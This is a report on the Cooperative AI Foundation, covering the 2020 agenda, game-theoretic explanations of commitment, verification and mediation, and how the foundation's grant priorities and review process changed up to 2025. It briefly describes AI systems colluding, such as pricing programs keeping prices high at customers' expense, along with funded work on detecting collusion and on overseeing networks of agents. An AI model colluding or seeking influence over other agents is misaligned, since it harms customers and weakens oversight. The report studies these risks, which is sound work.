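# Stated priorities and funded research in cooperative AI after 2020

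## The 2020 agenda, the foundation it led to, and the terms needed to judge its grants

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how artificial intelligence can help people, machines and organisations reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. Biologists, economists and political scientists have long asked why parties who would gain from working together often fail to do so, and by the 1990s computer scientists were writing programs that negotiate and bid in auctions. In December 2020 eight researchers, seven at Google's laboratory DeepMind and one at Oxford, proposed treating this work as a single subject in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), referred to here as the 2020 agenda. The 2020 agenda asked AI researchers, who had mostly worked on making individual systems more capable, to work on "social intelligence" as well, meaning the ability of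 groups to cooperate on the problems they face. Less than five months later, a Swiss nonprofit committed $15 million to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, to support such research.

### What the agenda proposed

Dafoe and colleagues wanted to keep the scope of cooperative AI narrow because they feared the term would otherwise spread to cover anything beneficial. They distinguished it from alignment, the effort to make an AI system want what its human principal wants. They saw alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which one party's wishes have priority. Cooperative AI takes everyone's preferences as given and addresses the "horizontal" problem of several parties whose preferences all count. Two people whose AI assistants are negotiating a contract still face that problem, even if each assistant serves its owner perfectly.

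Most of the difficulty lies in mixed-motive settings, where the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. A buyer and a seller, for example, both want the sale to happen but disagree about the price. Dafoe and colleagues noted that the vast majority of games in a standard catalogue of 144 simple two-player games allow some common gain. Yet the celebrated results in machine learning came from chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. To test whether the field's research leaned towards such games of pure conflict, they ran a keyword count on citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of citations of multi-agent work were to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. The keywords were a rough proxy, as they admit, and even 15% is a minority, so the count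 supports little more than the claim that machine learning neglected mixed-motive settings relative to these other fields.

They then sorted the abilities that cooperation needs into four groups, which their example of self-driving cars makes concrete:

- **Understanding** means predicting what others will do and grasping the beliefs and preferences behind it. A car needs to know whether the pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed it.
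- **Communication** means sharing information, including in cases where someone has a reason to mislead. A car idling in a narrow car park should be able to tell the drivers behind it that it is waiting for another car to pull out.
- **Commitment** means binding oneself to a future action, or to a rule for choosing one, so that others can rely on it. One driver will make room for another to cross several lanes only if the other is sure to keep moving.
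- **Institutions** are the norms, rules and organisations that shape everybody's choices at once, such as a congestion charge.

Understanding and communication fix cooperation failures caused by missing or wrong information, while commitment fixes those that remain even when every agent is fully informed. A project that teaches agents to model one another better may therefore be good work and still not fix the second kind of failure.

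Verification and mediation are not among the four headings, so a funder could support work under all four without funding either. Verification means checking what another party is, knows, has done or is bound to do, without having to trust its word. It appears in the agenda mainly among the devices for commitment, such as reputation platforms that help establish an agent's identity and tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors that could serve as evidence after a crash. Related cryptographic methods, which let a data owner permit one narrow use of the data and keep the rest private, come under communication. Mediation is cooperation reached through a third party that advises, proposes terms or acts for those who delegate to it. Dafoe and colleagues mention it once under communication, where an AI system might act as a trustworthy mediator, and again under commitment, where agents hand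 a decision to a trusted third party.

This report measures grants by commitment, verification and mediation (the three aims, from here on) instead of by the four headings because of the risks described in the agenda itself. Many of the abilities in question are dual-use, meaning that they help cooperation but also help deception, manipulation or coercion. Understanding a partner reveals the partner's weaknesses, and an agent that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesised that large, widely shared gains in cooperative ability would still do more good than harm. They argued that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard end up about level, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They conceded that this argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth, and less well for destructive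 coercion.

They also asked which abilities favour cooperation disproportionately. Their candidates included trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and commitments that need several parties' consent, such as contracts. They hedged each candidate with "perhaps" or "may", and nobody had shown that the list was right. But the list overlaps heavily with the three aims, and the Cooperative AI Foundation later adopted the underlying idea, stating a preference for "differential progress".

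### From a workshop to a charity

The agenda was written for a workshop on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The announcement, *Workshop: Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), named "mechanism design and mediation" as ways for machine learning to foster cooperation. Mechanism design means writing rules under which self-interested people end up doing what the designer hopes for. The call for papers listed ten topics, with multi-agent learning first and commitment problems fourth, though the order proves little. The list included trust and reputation but did not name verification. The four spotlight talks, to judge by their titles, dealt with coordination, social learning and assistance to humans, and none dealt with commitment.

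On 4 May 2021, six of the people behind the agenda and the workshop published a commentary in *Nature*. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If so, it needs dedicated funding, and the same commentary announced the foundation. An early version of the Cooperative AI Foundation's website still called it a "forthcoming charitable entity".

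The $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which has changed its name twice. According to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the organisation was founded in 2019 and renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it held assets of around $200 million. Its present name is Macroscopic Ventures, according to the forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry.

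Two groups have claimed some credit for the commitment. GovAI, the governance institute where the paper's lead author Allan Dafoe worked, has a page titled *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that presents the foundation as a result of the paper. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a London research organisation that works on the worst outcomes advanced AI could bring, above all conflicts that cause suffering on an enormous scale. Its staff write in *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* that the funder acted partly on their recommendations, and that three of them formed the team that set the foundation up. Lewis Hammond, one of the Center's research fellows in 2021, joined the team and later became the foundation's research director. The two accounts are compatible, since the paper supplied a research programme and the Center supplied advice and people. The Center's staff were satisfied with the rigour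 of their grant recommendations in 2021, but said they had usually looked into opportunities that reached them through their existing network and had made no progress on a systematic search.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's board drew on the same two circles. Its prospective trustees were Dafoe; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield; Dario Amodei; and Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The foundation's later list includes only the first three of these, plus Thore Graepel, another author of the agenda; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister; and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures who had earlier led research at the Center.

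### The three aims in one game

Suppose two firms agree to share data and leave the job to their AI agents. Each agent can send good data (cooperate) or junk (defect). If both cooperate, each firm gets 3. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector's firm gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both defect, each firm gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm gets more when its agent defects, whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both firms therefore end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

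**Multi-agent learning** means training several agents in a shared environment, usually by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Such training alone does not lead to cooperation in this game, because defecting always earns more on average. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns an average of 3*p* and defecting earns 1 + 4*p*. Two agents that each learn from their own reward will therefore tend towards mutual defection.

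A researcher can get around this by rewarding each agent for the total payoff. Cooperating is then always the better choice, because it raises the total from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector. But this changes the game, and an agent trained this way will keep cooperating with a selfish one, for a payoff of 0. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) make this criticism of most of the literature in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that cooperation between self-interested agents should be an equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. They credit some learning methods with achieving this. One of them, LOLA, anticipates how the partner will learn and can arrive at tit-for-tat when the game repeats. However, it handles only two players and needs either access to the partner's internal parameters or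 a model of the partner, which reduces its performance somewhat.

**Commitment** changes what the partner can expect. A flat promise to cooperate is useless here even if it binds, because the partner takes the 5. What works is a conditional commitment, to cooperate if and only if the partner does. The partner's choice is now between 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and Dafoe and colleagues regard the dilemma as solved at that point. Both sides can also bind themselves at once. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes an instruction that each player gives its representative: cooperate if the other's instruction is identical to this one, otherwise defect. A player who departs from it meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to depart. (Two players who both write "always defect" are in equilibrium too, so the device makes cooperation possible without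 guaranteeing it.)

The same ability to make binding commitments can also be used for extortion. One agent can commit to cooperate only if the other cooperates and then hands over 1.5 of its gain. The victim keeps 1.5 if it gives in and gets at most 1 if it refuses, so it gives in, and the extorter gets 4.5. A grant for research on commitment may therefore aid extortion, depending on which commitments the research makes easier.

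**Verification** matters because a commitment is worth little if neither side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Suppose two agents promise to cooperate, and each has a probability *q* of catching the other cheating in time to defect in return. An agent that cheats gets 1 if caught and 5 otherwise, for an average of *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 5 = 5 − 4*q*. Keeping the promise yields 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when *q* is at least 1/2. If *q* is only 1/4, cheating yields 4 on average.

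Checks therefore do not have to be perfect, but the detection rate they need depends on the stakes. If an undetected cheat could make 9 instead of 5, the detection rate would have to reach 3/4. In the original game, a fine that reduced a detected cheat's payoff to −3 would lower the required rate to 1/4. False alarms raise it. If the check wrongly flags an honest agent one time in ten, and the partner then defects, honesty yields 2.7 and *q* has to rise to 0.575. A research project on verification can target any of these numbers.

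**Mediation** lets each agent delegate its move to a third party, the mediator, which follows a published rule. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for the delegating agent if only one does. Ivanov and colleagues use this construction with other payoffs. In the data-sharing game it gives the following results, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other delegates |
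|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Delegate** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Delegating never gives an agent a lower payoff than defecting, and it gives a higher one when the other agent also delegates. Both delegating is an equilibrium in which each agent gets 3, and neither has to trust the other. But both have to trust the mediator to follow its rule, so there is still a verification problem, now about the mediator.

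The mediator in the table also has a weakness, because an agent facing a defector gets 1 whether or not it delegates. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and neither agent has an incentive to leave it. This matters in practice. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) reports that learning agents in simulations of several games did not all delegate to a mediator that punishes. Total welfare was higher with a mediator that steps in only when at least two agents delegate and leaves each of them at least as well off as its own choice would have.

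A mediator that only gives advice is weaker still. It achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent advised to cooperate would still rather defect and get the 5. It can help in other games, such as when two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each wants the other to swerve. The mediator can toss a coin to decide which driver to tell to swerve and which to tell to drive on. Each driver then does best by following the advice, provided the other does too.

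Some projects combine these devices with multi-agent learning. Ivanov and colleagues trained their mediator by reinforcement learning alongside the agents. They found that a mediator trained only to maximise total welfare could lead agents to stop delegating, so they added constraints to keep delegation worthwhile for each agent. Their method is multi-agent learning, but its purpose is mediation, and the foundation's grants have to be judged by purpose. A project serves one of the three aims if it develops or tests a way to bind, check or mediate, whatever the training method. It is general multi-agent learning if the agents simply learn to get better results together.

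## What the foundation said it would fund, 2021 to 2025

To judge grants by their purpose, we also need to know what the foundation asked applicants for. It stated its priorities several times between 2021 and 2025, and they became much narrower. In its early statements, it welcomed almost any work that might make AI better at cooperation. By 2025, applicants had to choose from a list of research areas, and the foundation gave priority to two of them, both about evaluating AI systems. The list also included commitment, verification and mediation, but not as priorities.

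### The first mission statement

On its first website, the Cooperative AI Foundation said its mission was to support research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. It defined cooperative intelligence as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, but acknowledged that researchers had yet to define those skills fully. It referred readers to the 2020 agenda and the commentary in *Nature* for more detail.

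The foundation said it would choose projects by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. A landmark result in its own field could still rank low on importance if it did little to help people build cooperative AI. A problem that several groups were racing to solve was also a poor candidate, because somebody would solve it anyway. Taken strictly, the neglectedness criterion counts against general multi-agent learning, which laboratories such as DeepMind were already working on, though the foundation did not draw that conclusion.

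The most concrete items the Cooperative AI Foundation initially wanted to fund were "metrics of cooperative success" and new benchmark environments, which are standard tests for comparing systems. The foundation regarded both as infrastructure for the field. It wanted to fund measurement well before it made evaluation a priority in 2025.

The Cooperative AI Foundation was still asking other people what it should do. It offered $5,000 to each speaker in an online seminar series, and asked would-be speakers to describe a research agenda it could support, argue that the agenda should be a priority, and say why it might not be. On its early website, the foundation told researchers that they could not yet apply for ordinary grants, but it also announced its first two: $500,000 for a game theory laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and $200,000 for a researcher in multi-agent learning at Oxford.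 Because these awards came before any open call, applicants and critics could compare them only with the mission statement.

### Differential progress

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first mission statement did not mention differential progress. Jesse Clifton, then a research analyst at the foundation, and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London, presented the idea in a seminar on 10 March 2022. According to the abstract in the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), they argued that skills which help an agent do well among other agents can reduce everyone's welfare, so the foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly raise it. The foundation's current mission page states the same position and calls the seminar "recent", so the foundation probably added the passage in 2022.

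On the page, the foundation says it prefers progress on cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones. It defines cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare "in a wide range of environments". It gives two examples of dual-use capabilities, both of which the 2020 agenda had already warned about. One is understanding other agents, and the other is making commitments, which can be used for coercive threats as well as fair agreements.

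The statement therefore does not endorse commitment research in general, since commitment is one of its examples of the danger. A project on commitment meets the standard only if it does more to make fair promises easier than to make threats easier. Verification raises a similar problem, because a victim who can check that a threat is binding has more reason to give in.

Applying the standard requires a measure of social welfare, and the data-sharing game from the previous section shows why a good one is hard to find. A fair conditional commitment and the extortion deal both give the two firms a total of 6, split 3 and 3 under the commitment and 4.5 and 1.5 under extortion. If social welfare means the total, an ability to extort raises it as much as an ability to reach fair agreements. Using the lower of the two payoffs instead ranks the fair agreement higher (3 against 1.5), but extortion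 still counts as an improvement on mutual defection, where each firm gets 1.

The words about a wide range of environments suggest another approach. Suppose a share *r* of partners refuse on principle to give in to an extorter. Each refusal leads back to mutual defection, so the extorter's encounters produce an average total of 6 − 4*r*, or 5 if a quarter of partners refuse. A fair commitment still produces 6, because these partners have no reason to reject it. A test reveals the harm only if it includes partners who resist, so a good metric has to cover many kinds of partner.

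Clifton and Martin presented only early-stage work on such measurements. In its 2025 call, the foundation still invited research on how far differential progress is possible at all. It had adopted the principle years earlier, though no one could yet use it to score applications with much precision.

A member of the foundation's staff discussed the dual-use problem in *Cooperative AI*, a personal post on the EA Forum. The staff member wrote that the 2020 agenda's list of abilities sounded dangerous on first reading, but that other people are developing these abilities anyway. The post therefore argues that the field should study them as they emerge and try to steer them, instead of pushing each one forward.

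This argument is reasonable for understanding and communication, since language models tend to get better at both as they become generally more capable. It is weaker for commitment, because a more capable model does not automatically gain a way to bind itself that its partner can check, so somebody has to build one.

### The open call of 2024

The Cooperative AI Foundation's open call for 2024 appeared in December 2023, judging by the listing in DevelopmentAid's *Call for Proposals* (2023). The foundation said it wanted to keep the scope "as wide as possible" within its mission, and it welcomed applicants from outside computer science. Projects had to address a problem of cooperation involving AI, typically one involving several artificial agents, or several people and at least one artificial agent. The results also had to be potentially relevant to the most advanced systems, including future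 ones.

A notice of the call by Vota (2024), in *Apply Now*, gave four examples of open questions:

- how to evaluate the cooperation-relevant properties of systems such as large language models;
- whether special properties of AI systems, such as transparency or the ease of copying them, affect cooperation;
- how to use AI to improve cooperation between humans on a large scale;
- how to shape the training and interactions of AI systems so that they cooperate more, or less.

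Commitment, verification and mediation do not appear in any of the four questions. Transparency can help one agent check another, and tools for human cooperation can include mediators, but an applicant could answer either of those questions without working on any of the three. The question about shaping how systems train and interact is the closest of the four to multi-agent learning.

The foundation had its own list of research directions that it would be "especially excited" to support, though it called the list brief and incomplete and told applicants with other ideas not to be discouraged. It most clearly explained its preference for work that could have very large effects, such as AI tools for collective decisions that could serve vast populations, and technical research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI systems. It was less excited about narrower applications, such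 as coordination between autonomous vehicles. The 2020 agenda had used self-driving cars to illustrate all four of its groups of abilities.

In its September 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation explained that it wanted a broad portfolio first, to learn what worked in such a new field, and "bolder bets" afterwards. It described its aim as understanding and controlling cooperation, and chose "control" over "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems can be undesirable, as when two shops' pricing programs keep prices high at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues had already warned that cooperative skill can serve to exclude others. A funder that wants to control cooperation has reason to pay for work on preventing it, but none of the three aims covers such work.

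### The areas of the 2025 call

In *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (18 December 2024), the Cooperative AI Foundation reported that a large majority of the year's proposals to its broad call were out of scope, and that many of the rest did not match its priorities. The foundation blamed its own failure to communicate what cooperative AI was and which work it valued most, and it changed both the scope and the review process. Under its *Research Grants 2025*, every proposal had to fit at least one listed area.

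The foundation's website lists six funding areas, but Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice for the 18 January 2025 deadline, lists eight. The other two are collusion and multi-agent security. The foundation published a page on each, so applicants for that deadline probably had eight areas to choose from.

| Area | What the foundation asked for | Connection with the three aims |
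|---|---|---|
| Evaluating capabilities (high priority) | Definitions, tests and causes of abilities relevant to cooperation | None by name |
| Evaluating propensities (high priority) | Definitions, tests and causes of tendencies such as fairness or spite | None by name |
| Incentives among AI agents | Ways to make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents | Commitment |
| Information and transparency | Ways to overcome the problems caused by private information | Verification |
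| AI for human cooperation | Tools for negotiation, conflict resolution and collective decisions | Mediation |
| Networks of agents | Research on instability and correlated failures, and tools for oversight | Some agent infrastructure |
| Collusion (in the list of eight) | Detection and prevention of unwanted cooperation | Checks by an overseer |
| Multi-agent security (in the list of eight) | Vulnerabilities of groups of agents, and defences | None by name |

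The two high-priority areas are based on the distinction between what a system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). An agent may be able to recognise a fair deal and still tend to cheat. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation asked for definitions of these capabilities, tests of them on frontier systems and research on how they arise. It was particularly likely to fund metrics that separate desirable from undesirable uses. This is the same measurement problem as in 2022, and a total-welfare score that cannot distinguish extortion from fair dealing would not solve it.

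The foundation's examples of propensities in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* include valuing a certain idea of fairness, seeking influence over other agents, vengefulness and spite. Some propensities can either help or harm cooperation. A readiness to punish, for example, may keep a partner honest or prolong a feud. The foundation also warned researchers not to confuse cooperativeness with pure altruism. An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, and the foundation doubted that anyone would deploy one in most real situations. It wanted agents to have propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when some other agents try to exploit them.

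In both areas, the foundation expected studies of causes to reach general conclusions, for example about how a feature of training produces a propensity. It also asked whether good propensities persist through further training.

Such studies can inform work on the three aims without adding to it. For example, testing whether a language model keeps its promises when nobody can observe it would help show how much verification the model's partners need, but it would not give them a way to verify anything. The foundation could therefore follow its 2025 priorities closely without funding any commitment device, verification method or mediator.

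### Where the three aims appear in the call

The foundation covered commitment under incentives, asking in *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* for "scalable and secure methods for inter-agent commitments and contracting". It listed this as one of four items under peer incentivisation, in which agents reward or penalise one another without a central authority. The other three were realistic models of such incentives, infrastructure for third parties to enforce norms, and ways to reduce the waste that sanctions cause. Commitments appear once more, in a request for infrastructure to support them and social norms.

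The same area covers opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its actions will change what the other agent learns. LOLA, the learning method described in the previous section, is an example. A grant in this area may therefore belong to multi-agent learning or to commitment, and the area's name is not enough to classify it.

The foundation especially wanted methods for peer incentives and opponent shaping to have three properties. If everyone adopts the method, the outcome should very probably have high social welfare, and nobody should gain by abandoning it. The method should also still work when some agents do not adopt it. In the data-sharing game, a rule of always cooperating has only the first property.

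The instruction to cooperate only with an agent that has the identical instruction does better on the other two. But an agent following it also defects against a well-meaning partner whose instruction has the same effect but different wording. That is a serious limitation among agents from many developers, and it may help explain why the foundation asked for methods that scale.

In *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, the foundation invited work on agents that conditionally reveal and verify private information. For example, a firm in the data-sharing game might prove that its data are good before handing them over, on condition that the other firm does the same. The foundation also asked how access to an agent's source code could help people understand and control how much it cooperates. This question is closely related to commitment, because an agent that reads its partner's code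 may learn what the partner is bound to do.

These items cover checks on what a party knows and what it will do, but include little about checking who an agent is or what it has done. The foundation came somewhat nearer to checking identity or history in *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, where it mentioned "infrastructure for AI agents", such as interaction protocols, as part of research on which networks of agents are robust. In *Collusion*, it also requested methods for detecting secret cooperation. These methods check behaviour too, but they serve an overseer who wants the cooperation to fail, so they do not help two parties rely on each other.

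Mediation is the least explicit of the three. In *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, the foundation asked for tools that improve the collective outcomes of negotiation, bargaining and conflict resolution. It also asked for tools that help people with conflicting interests make collective decisions, and tools for designing institutions. A system that proposes terms to both sides of a dispute is a mediator in the sense used here, but a tool that only gives each side better information is not, though it may also improve the outcome.

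None of the six areas mentions a mediator to which AI agents could delegate their moves, as in the game in the previous section. An applicant could probably still have proposed one as mechanism design, which falls under the incentives area.

### What the foundation excluded

The foundation's exclusions affected multi-agent learning more than its priorities did. It did not expect to fund work in which agents share rewards, or work that assumes control over how every agent is designed and trained. More generally, it thought the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives, and it was much less likely to value work on fully cooperative settings. It also usually ruled out work on aligning one artificial agent with one human.

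A learning project could still qualify for funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation if its agents were self-interested, but by 2025 the foundation preferred benchmarks that tested large language models and agents built on them. It would consider benchmarks for multi-agent reinforcement learning if they were highly novel and complex, captured dynamics likely to recur at larger scale or with other ways of learning, or concerned an important setting where reinforcement learning agents were likely to remain in use.

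Other exclusions were narrower. The foundation believed that few crucial problems truly involve zero-shot coordination, in which an agent works with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together, because agents usually have at least a few encounters to learn from. It asked applicants who disagreed to make a case. It considered auctions, a traditional subject of mechanism design, too narrow to be a priority. Research on secure communication had to enable cooperation that would not happen otherwise. For example, a method that lets a wary agent disclose a fact safely might qualify, but an encrypted channel between two agents that already want to share information would not.

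The Cooperative AI Foundation named opponent shaping and peer incentives as potentially dual-use. For example, an agent that can steer what its partner learns might teach the partner to cooperate, or to accept poor terms. The foundation said it would not fund work whose contribution to the risks outweighed its positive impact. It also asked whether any proposal could have harmful consequences, such as helping to develop more dangerous systems, and whether the applicants managed those risks appropriately. Reviewers could still fund a dual-use project if they judged that its benefits outweighed its risks.

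The Cooperative AI Foundation applied the narrower scope to research grants but gave doctoral students more freedom. For fellowships due to be announced in January 2026, it described its list of research priorities as "by no means exhaustive" and told students they could choose another topic within cooperative AI.

### Two baselines for a claim of drift

No mission statement, strategy or call from these years put the three aims first. Anyone who claims that the foundation drifted away from them therefore has to specify a baseline, and there are two reasonable choices.

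One baseline is the 2020 agenda, which the foundation referred to for details of its mission. Commitment and institutions are two of the agenda's four groups of abilities, so if the foundation had funded neither, it would have neglected half of the groups. But Dafoe and colleagues did not say how much money each group should get. They also wrote as researchers "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning, and they called for training environments in which agents could learn cooperative abilities and researchers could measure them. Grants for multi-agent learning and benchmarks are thus consistent with the agenda, particularly when they concern mixed-motive settings. A critic using this baseline could complain of an imbalance but would struggle to show that such grants were out of place.

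The other possible standard is what the foundation had told applicants by the time of each grant. Before December 2023 this was the mission statement, along with a preference for differential progress from about 2022. In 2024 it was a deliberately broad call, and in 2025 it was the list of areas with its priorities and exclusions. By this standard, a 2025 grant for evaluating language models is what the foundation had asked for. Making no grants on commitment would be a serious gap against the 2020 agenda, but by this standard it would leave only a small part of one lower-priority area unfunded.

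A project on learning with shared rewards could have fitted the 2021 mission statement, but it would have fallen outside the incentives area in 2025. It would therefore be unfair to criticise a 2022 grant for breaking the 2025 rules.

The three aims are a stricter standard than either baseline. Comparing the grants with them shows how much money went to the means of binding, checking and mediating, but a low figure would not by itself prove that the foundation had broken its word. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, includes protocols for identity, reputation and commitment among its subjects, but that wording came too late to be a standard for grants made up to 2025.

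## How the foundation chose proposals and recruited researchers

The research a funder supports depends on who applies and who judges the applications, as well as on its stated priorities. The Cooperative AI Foundation found its first grantees without an open call. It relied on outside advisers to judge proposals in 2024, then gave most of that responsibility to its own staff in 2025. It also tried to recruit new researchers to the field through workshops, summer schools and doctoral fellowships.

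### Grants before the open call

The foundation made its first two grants, at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, before any open call. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the Carnegie Mellon grant went to a new laboratory led by Vincent Conitzer, and the foundation's donor promised it another $3 million. The Oxford grant allowed Christian Schroeder de Witt to join Jakob Foerster's laboratory on multi-agent learning. Anyone with an urgent or exceptional case could use a form to request a smaller grant.

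The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants list, as updated in December 2024, includes seven projects that had begun by the end of 2023, before the open programme's first year. Four of these grants went to people whom the foundation's website lists as advisers or affiliates: Conitzer, Foerster, Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington and Akbir Khan, a doctoral student at University College London. Although some of them may have taken up the role after receiving the grant, most of the early money went to researchers whom the foundation already knew or soon recruited. The early portfolio therefore probably reflects the foundation's contacts as much as any ranking of topics, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

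### The procedure in 2024

In 2024, the foundation set four deadlines, and every applicant submitted a full proposal. The foundation's technical staff read the proposals first and decided which to send to external reviewers. A committee of outside advisers, who were senior researchers, then made recommendations to the trustees. In its review of the year, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) said it had wanted the advisers' expertise and had hoped to reduce the bias that can arise when very few people make decisions.

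The procedure changed during the year. Staff could not keep up with the number of applications, so the foundation hired contractors as extra reviewers. When advisers were unavailable, it sometimes asked other senior researchers to sit on the committee. In the third round, because of feedback from the trustees, the committee also began to meet at an earlier stage and could overrule the internal reviewers about which proposals went to external review. In the first two rounds, the committee did not reconsider unusual proposals that an internal reviewer had turned down.

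### The review of December 2024

The Cooperative AI Foundation funded three proposals in 2024, for about £660,000 in total. Two more, worth about £170,000, were awaiting revisions. The foundation had spent less than half of its grants budget for the year, so the budget must have been more than £1.3 million.

A large majority of the proposals were out of scope. The foundation accepted three, one after a revision and the other two with conditions.

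Staff and reviewers had also spent a lot of time on applications that were never likely to succeed. When in doubt, they sent a proposal on to the next stage. They wrote detailed comments for many rejected applicants, who often took any comments as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that were very unlikely to win funding in any form. Several applicants whose ideas the foundation liked never reapplied, although it had encouraged them to.

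The foundation was also unhappy with how it made decisions. Outsiders had the most power over its grants, and this work was understandably not their top priority. Nobody was directly accountable for the decisions, and the committee's membership changed from round to round, which made it hard to learn from earlier ones. The foundation's complaints were about quality and efficiency, and it did not report that the committee had favoured or neglected any topic.

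### What changed in 2025

For 2025, the foundation asked for a pre-proposal of up to two pages and invited only the strongest applicants to submit a full proposal. Those applicants received reviewers' comments before the final decision instead of after it, and could revise their proposals in response. The foundation planned two rounds a year instead of four.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also moved responsibility for final recommendations from its advisers to its staff. Advisers would still review the shortlist and the staff's recommendations, and could add independent recommendations. The foundation expected this to align grants more closely with its overall strategy. If it did, the grants made from 2025 onwards are better evidence of the foundation's own priorities than those made in 2024.

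The foundation accepted that quicker decisions at the first stage would lead it to reject some good proposals. It argued that its impact depends on how much good research it makes happen, and that avoiding every mistaken rejection would take too many resources. This is a sensible argument for a small staff, but mistaken rejections may be more common in some topics than others. A reviewer, particularly one who is not a cryptographer, can probably recognise a promising benchmark from two pages more easily than a promising cryptographic check between agents.

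The new approach to feedback was more clearly biased. Staff would write comments for only a few applicants, favouring especially promising young researchers and relatively strong proposals in the two high-priority areas, both of which concerned evaluation. A middling proposal on evaluation was therefore more likely to get comments than an equally good one on commitment.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* lists five criteria: impact, tractability, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. Reviewers apply them to each proposal by itself, so a project gets no credit for filling a gap in the portfolio. The neglectedness criterion comes closest to rewarding this, but it also counts against proposals with commercial value, which might include identity or contracting systems for AI agents. The foundation warned applicants that theory with very restrictive assumptions was less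 likely to be relevant to future systems. This is another obstacle for commitment research, because some of its neatest results assume that agents can read each other's instructions exactly.

The foundation also opened an early-career track for projects of up to £100,000 and 12 months, carried out mainly by one person. Reviewers of these proposals also consider how much the grant would advance a promising researcher's career. The foundation expected most applicants to be within two or three years of finishing a doctorate, but was open to slightly more senior people. The track's first grant went to Sophia Hatz, an associate professor at Uppsala University, for work on measuring the coercive capabilities of AI systems.

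In July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed three grants that began that year and said it had made four others. That was seven grants in about half a year, up from three in all of 2024, though some of the seven may have come from proposals left over from 2024, and one was for a scoping study by a peace research institute.

### Advisers and conflicts of interest

Several of the foundation's advisers and trustees work on multi-agent learning. Foerster runs a laboratory on the subject, Jaques studies how agents learn from one another, and the trustee Thore Graepel is a prominent multi-agent researcher at Google DeepMind. Others have different interests. Conitzer's laboratory works on game theory, and the trustee Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar.

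The Cooperative AI Foundation's rules for 2025 allowed its advisers, affiliates and contractors to apply for grants. The foundation said that it would manage conflicts of interest under its policies and that external reviewers would play an important role in assessing these applications. The rule is defensible because a ban would have excluded some of the best-qualified people in the field.

External review can limit an adviser's influence over his or her own application, but it does less to counter experts' possible bias towards work similar to their own. There is no evidence of this bias here. But under the 2024 procedure, the advisers' committee was the last to assess proposals before the trustees, so its preferences could have affected the result without anyone breaking a rule.

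### The NeurIPS workshops

The workshops of 2020 and 2021 give some idea of the research available when the foundation started. The organisers invited papers on commitment problems and on trust and reputation in both years.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2020) lists 20 accepted papers on its page for the first workshop, in addition to the four spotlight talks. Judging by the titles, none of the 20 is about verification. One is close to the topic of commitment because it studies delegation to autonomous agents in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which everyone may lose if the group contributes too little. Two others are about correlated equilibrium, the theory behind a mediator that only gives advice. At least three are about reward learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants. This topic belongs more to alignment than to cooperative AI.

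The foundation and DeepMind sponsored the second workshop, which focused on giving AI systems an incentive to cooperate and helping them coordinate once they have one. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021), the organisers accepted 35 papers. Roughly half the titles concern multi-agent learning, and none mentions a commitment device or a way to verify what another party has done. Two papers deal with how agents bargain and form coalitions, but neither deals with mediators.

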